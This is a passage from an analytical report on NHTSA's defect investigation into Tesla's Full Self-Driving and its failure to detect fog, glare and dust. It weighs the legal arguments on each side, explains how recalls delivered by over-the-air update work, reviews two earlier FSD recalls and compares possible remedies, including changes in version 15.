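The 2016 bulletin applies these principles to automation. One example is an electronic gearshift that gives no physical cue to the selected gear, so a driver might get out believing the car is in park. NHTSA wrote that the design may pose an unreasonable risk unless it guards against this mistake, for instance with an effective warning. FSD could mislead a driver in a similar way if it keeps driving after its cameras can no longer see the road.

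### Tesla's best argument

Tesla can argue that the driver is the safeguard. It tells drivers to supervise FSD at all times, and a Level 2 system does not have to ask them to take over. Anyone watching the road should notice fog or low sun. On this view, the detector is an extra aid, and the driver's job is the same whether or not it issues an alert.

The low number of crashes also helps Tesla. Nine crashes among 3,203,754 cars is about one for every 356,000, and only one is known to have killed anyone. People also crash in fog and glare. Without a comparison of FSD with human drivers or rival systems in similar conditions, Tesla can argue that NHTSA's evidence has the same gap as the government's did in *X-Cars*.

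Finally, Tesla can argue that its software has improved. If newer versions recognize fog earlier or see better through glare, the old crashes are a poor guide to future risk. This kind of argument can work. In the braking case, NHTSA gave weight to the steep fall in reports, even though *Carburetors* suggests that a falling trend does not make a dangerous defect acceptable.

### How NHTSA could answer

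*Wheels* is NHTSA's strongest reply to the argument about driver supervision. Tesla could foresee that some drivers would leave FSD on in fog or pay less attention after weeks of uneventful driving, and this is easier to show because Tesla promoted FSD as able to drive in difficult conditions. Telling drivers to supervise may reduce the risk, but Tesla still has to allow for ordinary lapses. NHTSA may not need to prove misuse in every crash, since a driver can watch the road as instructed and still not know that the cameras have missed a stopped car.

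The nine crashes don't include cases where the detector missed fog but the driver braked in time, so the error counts that NHTSA requested in July could reveal many more failures. The counts could also help Tesla if they show that misses are very rare.

NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" during driving, so it can argue that the failures will continue. Suppose, using invented figures, that they cause four crashes a year for another ten years and that one crash in nine kills someone. There would be 40 crashes and four or five deaths. If an update prevented a third of the crashes, there would still be about 27 crashes and three deaths. A single known death is far too little evidence to establish a fatality rate. But under *Carburetors*, Tesla would struggle to call even the lower figures negligible once NHTSA had proved a defect.

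The crashes also support NHTSA's case. They show a pattern of late or missing alerts, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. If Tesla's files also show why the detector fails, for instance because its training data included almost no dust storms, NHTSA would depend less on the crash count, since it considers a record of failures unnecessary when the cause of a software defect is known.

NHTSA might also try to treat the fault as safety-related in itself. One case it cites for that principle, a 1978 lawsuit against Ford over windshield wipers, involved a loss of visibility. The comparison is imperfect because a broken wiper takes away the driver's view, while the view stays the same when FSD fails to detect fog. Tesla would say the driver could still prevent the crash. NHTSA would have to show that, without an alert, drivers often realize too late that they need to act.

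## What a recall by software update could fix

If Tesla recalls FSD, it will probably deliver the remedy as an over-the-air update, as it does new features. A recall update can contain the same code as an ordinary one. An update becomes a recall when Tesla reports to NHTSA that the cars have a safety defect, which triggers several legal duties.

| | Ordinary update | Recall update |
|---|---|---|
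| Report to NHTSA | No defect report | A public report describing the defect, the cars and the remedy |
| Notice to owners | Release notes, in as much detail as Tesla likes | A letter explaining the defect and the risk |
| Price | Tesla can charge for it or limit it to subscribers | Free |
| Progress | Tesla need not publish any figures | Quarterly reports on how many cars have the remedy |
| If it works badly | Tesla decides what to do | NHTSA can open a recall query, hold a hearing and order further action |

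These duties matter more for software that changes every few weeks. In 2024 Tesla removed the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert without needing anyone's approval. If the chime had been part of a recall remedy, NHTSA could have challenged its removal. But a recall doesn't guarantee that the remedy will work, as NHTSA's doubts about the Autopilot remedy show.

### The emergency-light update of 2021

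Two months into the Autopilot investigation, in a letter dated October 12, 2021, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that if the company uses a wireless update to fix or reduce a safety defect, it must also file a recall notice on time. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla had sent some cars software that detected flashing emergency lights in low light, alerted the driver and changed the car's speed.

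That rule does not require a recall for every safety improvement. Tesla could argue that the car was already reasonably safe, so there was no defect to mitigate. To test that argument, NHTSA required Tesla to list the incidents that had prompted the update and explain why only some models received it. For each emergency-scene crash under investigation, Tesla had to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. It also had to state whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal basis.

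Tesla recalled Autopilot two years later, but that remedy dealt with driver attention, not the detection of emergency lights. The letter therefore shows how NHTSA reads the law, but it remains unclear how far the agency will go to enforce that reading.

NHTSA's position may discourage a company from releasing an improvement if doing so looks like admitting that the old version was defective. But holding it back is risky too, because the five-day deadline for reporting a defect runs whether or not the company has released a fix.

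### Two earlier recalls of FSD

While FSD was still in beta, Tesla issued two recalls over how it behaved at intersections. The first, 22V037 in January 2022, concerned an optional "rolling stop" feature that let cars pass through all-way stops at low speed without stopping. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with an over-the-air update.

The second recall, 23V085, was much larger. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four road situations and asked for a recall, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. After a series of meetings, Tesla filed its report on February 15, three weeks after the request. The recall covered 362,758 cars, which Fortune (2023) described as every vehicle equipped with the Beta. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes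 for 2022.45.10* lists the changes:

- At certain yellow lights, the car weighs how hard it would have to brake against how long it would take to clear the intersection.
- Before stop signs, it slows down in a way the driver can feel more clearly.
- It responds earlier to speed limit signs, and a glow appears on the screen if the set speed is more than 50% over the limit. Drivers can no longer set FSD to exceed the limit by a fixed number of miles per hour.
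- If it goes straight on from a turn lane, it treats the move as a lane change and signals.

Tesla told owners that every later release containing FSD Beta would include the remedy. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Tesla has since rebuilt the software. The notes for version 13.2.1, in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), describe upgrades to every part of an "end-to-end driving network". In such a network, the car's behavior at a yellow light may come from training rather than from a rule that an engineer can identify.

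When NHTSA acknowledged Tesla's recall report, it told the company to amend the report and reminded it that the report must describe the program for remedying the defect. Tesla had until mid-April to send letters to owners.

*Full self-driving software may cause crash*, an online listing of the recall data, gives a completion rate of 96.5%, which leaves about 12,700 cars without the remedy. No published study shows whether the changes prevented crashes. ODI's 2025 investigation of FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes shows that the recall did not end FSD's problems at intersections, but it does not prove that the remedy failed, because it concerns mostly different behavior and newer software.

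Neither recall followed an engineering analysis of FSD. The second came during the engineering analysis of Autopilot (EA22002), and vindecoder.site's *NHTSA Campaign #23V085000* lists it under that case. NHTSA also did not need a record of injuries. According to AARP, Tesla had received 18 warranty claims that might have been related before the second recall, but no reports of injury or death.

The two recalls probably moved quickly because the behavior was easy to demonstrate. Anyone in the car can see it roll through a stop sign, and Tesla had designed it to do that. A missing fog alert is harder to prove because someone has to establish what the cameras could detect and when the alert should have come.

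### Six possible remedies

Tesla would choose the remedy, and NHTSA would judge whether it was adequate. Some changes could prevent crashes without fixing either the detection or the warnings.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost | Could older cars support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive detector | Missed fog, glare or dust | More false alarms, unless the detector itself improves | A lower threshold, yes; a larger neural network, perhaps not |
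| Earlier and louder alerts | Late or unnoticed warnings | Annoyance | Yes, if the detector recognizes the problem early enough |
| Slowing down | The danger, not the missing warning | Slower trips and a risk of being hit from behind | Yes |
| Refusing to engage | Drivers who start FSD in bad conditions | Lost use | Yes |
| Stricter driver monitoring | Slow reactions by distracted drivers | More nagging | Yes, but less well without a cabin camera |
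| Radar or better cameras | The limits of the present cameras | Parts, labor and workshop visits | Only with new parts, and perhaps a new computer |

### A better detector and clearer alerts

The simplest recall would install Tesla's updated detector in every car. According to Tesla's own analysis, however, six of the nine crashes would probably have happened the same way even with the update, and NHTSA is also suspicious of the updated version. Some cars may also be unable to run it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it planned to find out the "scope of compatible vehicles".

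Tesla already has separate versions of FSD for different hardware. It designed version 13 for full-resolution video from its Hardware 4 (AI4) computer and began releasing it to owners with that computer in late 2024, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025). If the newer detector depends on that video, Hardware 3 cars would need a separate version. Tesla could instead lower the alert threshold of the detector already in Hardware 3 cars, but their drivers would then get more false alarms.

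Bringing back the red "FSD Degraded" message and its chime would be easy on any car that used to have them. It would help a driver who missed a silent yellow message, but would not have helped in a crash where the detector recognized nothing or the alert came immediately before impact.

Tesla could make the alerts less annoying by matching them to the danger, with a silent notice for light haze and a chime when FSD can no longer detect a stopped car far enough ahead. In its July letter, NHTSA asked whether the severity of a condition affects whether FSD hands control back to the driver. A recall can include this kind of change, since the 2023 remedy added a visual alert.

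### Slowing down

A slower car can stop for an obstacle that becomes detectable at a shorter distance. The next table shows the highest speed from which a car could stop in time at each detection distance. It assumes a dry road, braking at 0.7 g, and a delay before braking of half a second if FSD brakes or 2.5 seconds if the driver does. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Teslas.

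| Distance at which the obstacle becomes detectable | Top speed if FSD brakes | Top speed if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ft | 39 mph | 21 mph |
| 200 ft | 58 mph | 37 mph |
| 300 ft | 72 mph | 50 mph |

To choose a safe speed, FSD needs to estimate how far it can see, which is harder than recognizing fog. If it overestimates the distance, it will still drive too fast.

Slowing down creates a risk of being hit from behind. Suppose FSD slows to 37 mph in fog, and a driver behind, traveling at 70 mph, first sees the Tesla 200 feet ahead. With a 2.5-second reaction time on a dry road, that driver would get about 173 feet closer to the Tesla before matching its speed. On a wet road with braking at 0.4 g, the driver would need about 212 feet and would hit the Tesla.

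Tesla's software has slowed cars in poor visibility before, on older hardware. In June 2021, an owner of a camera-only car complained that Autopilot slowed too much in heavy rain, displaying "Speed Limited for Visibility", and once shut off altogether, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Vision Is Improving In Heavy Rain*. Tesla's later updates eased the problem, but an update that reduces needless slowing could also let the car go too fast when the cameras are impaired.

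### Refusing to drive

FSD is already unavailable in some bad weather. A writer for CleanTechnica (2026) recalled that it sometimes would not activate and at other times gave a warning, but had not realized that it often failed to detect such conditions. This remedy is weak because the software cannot block FSD in fog that it does not detect. A check at the start of a trip would also not stop FSD from driving into a dust storm 40 miles down the road. If FSD shut off abruptly in the storm, the driver would have to take over and might see no better than the cameras.

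For glare, Tesla could add a check that does not depend on the cameras. The car can calculate from its position, heading and clock whether the sun is low and straight ahead. At Arizona's latitude, the sun takes roughly an hour to cross the lowest ten degrees of the sky, so under a strict rule, someone driving toward the sunset could lose FSD for the last hour of every day, even under thick cloud. A milder rule would lower the alert threshold only during that hour, so any extra false alarms would occur only then. The check would not help with fog or dust.

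### Watching the driver

Stricter monitoring would help a distracted driver respond sooner. In the earlier braking example, an attentive driver responded about 2.5 seconds sooner than a distracted one. FSD could require hands on the wheel whenever its view was poor, but only if it detected the problem.

The driver monitor is also imperfect. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that it may alert an attentive driver or fail to alert an inattentive one. Teslarati reported that version 14.3.3, released in June 2026, aimed to improve the monitoring after Tesla had reportedly scaled it back. *Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes* (Reed, 2026) reports that version 15 then made it less strict in the faster driving profiles. Version 15 also lets the cabin camera check more drivers who are wearing hats or sunglasses, as many people do in low sun.

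NHTSA has separately objected to an FSD function that recommended turning the system on when a driver might be unable to supervise it continuously. The agency warned Tesla that these recommendations could encourage drowsy or impaired people to use FSD and lead drivers to rely on it too much. A recall that tightened monitoring but kept such prompts would give drivers conflicting messages.

### Adding hardware

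Radar would give FSD a second source of information in fog and glare, but a software update can't install it. Assuming parts and labor cost $500 a car, fitting radar to all 3.2 million cars would cost about $1.6 billion. Tesla would also have to train its software to use the new sensor. Some older cars still have the radar that Tesla switched off, but Tesla would have to adapt FSD to use it.

A hardware recall is less likely because NHTSA currently describes the alleged defect in terms of detection and warnings rather than the choice of sensors. If cameras alone can reliably support detection and warnings, Tesla can fix it without new parts.

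If the cameras or computers in Hardware 3 cars cannot handle poor visibility, Tesla could restrict FSD on those cars by software update, much as it removed rolling stops. That would be cheaper than replacing hardware, but owners who paid for FSD would lose part of what they bought.

### What version 15 changed

Tesla started releasing FSD version 15 to customers on November 21, 2026, and planned a wider release in December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). The update initially went only to newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*), so it did not reach most of the cars in the investigation at that point.

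The change most relevant to the case is to the car's speed. Tesla says version 15 chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Tesla has not published the speeds or any tests in fog. Reed's account of the release notes includes better detection of road debris, potholes and deep standing water, but no change to the degradation detector or its alerts. Tesla may have changed them without listing it.

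Tesla also says that the new version improves the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold, but it has not published the starting rate. Faisal reported Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions with the new version, which implies about 2,000 miles before the update. Even if Tesla's claim is accurate, it covers driving in general, not poor visibility specifically. If Tesla counts the times when drivers took over, the figure could miss the failure NHTSA is investigating, because drivers who do not know that the cameras have lost their view have less reason to intervene.

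A new display called Reality View could make that problem worse. According to Schock, it combines the camera images into a three-dimensional scene and uses generative AI to fill the gaps. In fog, a convincing picture of the road might reassure a driver when the cameras are missing something. Nobody has published evidence that this happens, and Tesla could prevent it by blurring or blanking the parts of the scene the cameras cannot see.

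An earlier 2026 release, version 14.2.2.5, dealt more directly with one cause of glare. It added an alert for residue on the inside of the windshield in front of the camera, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*. Residue scatters sunlight across the picture, so cleaning it off should help. The alert would not help when a car with clean glass is driving straight into the sun.

### Could updates end the case without a recall?

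ODI could close the case if software updates had made the hazard small. It closed its investigations of unexpected braking after reports fell steeply and of remote parking after software updates. For FSD, Tesla would need evidence specifically from driving in fog, glare and dust, for both Hardware 3 and Hardware 4 cars. A release that began in late November with a few recent Model Ys cannot yet provide that evidence.

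Tesla may already have had to tell NHTSA about some of the changes in version 15. In July the agency asked for details of any relevant change that Tesla might release within the next 120 days, including whether the company would file a recall for it. If the 120 days began on the date of the letter, they ended on October 30, three weeks before version 15 was released. If they began on September 23, when Tesla's answer was due, they run until January 21, 2027, and include the release.

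If the older software had a safety defect, Tesla would have to file a recall even if an ordinary update had already fixed most of the cars. NHTSA told Tesla about this requirement in 2021. The recall would matter most to owners whose cars could not run the new version or had not installed it, because they would get a letter explaining the danger and Tesla would owe them a free remedy.
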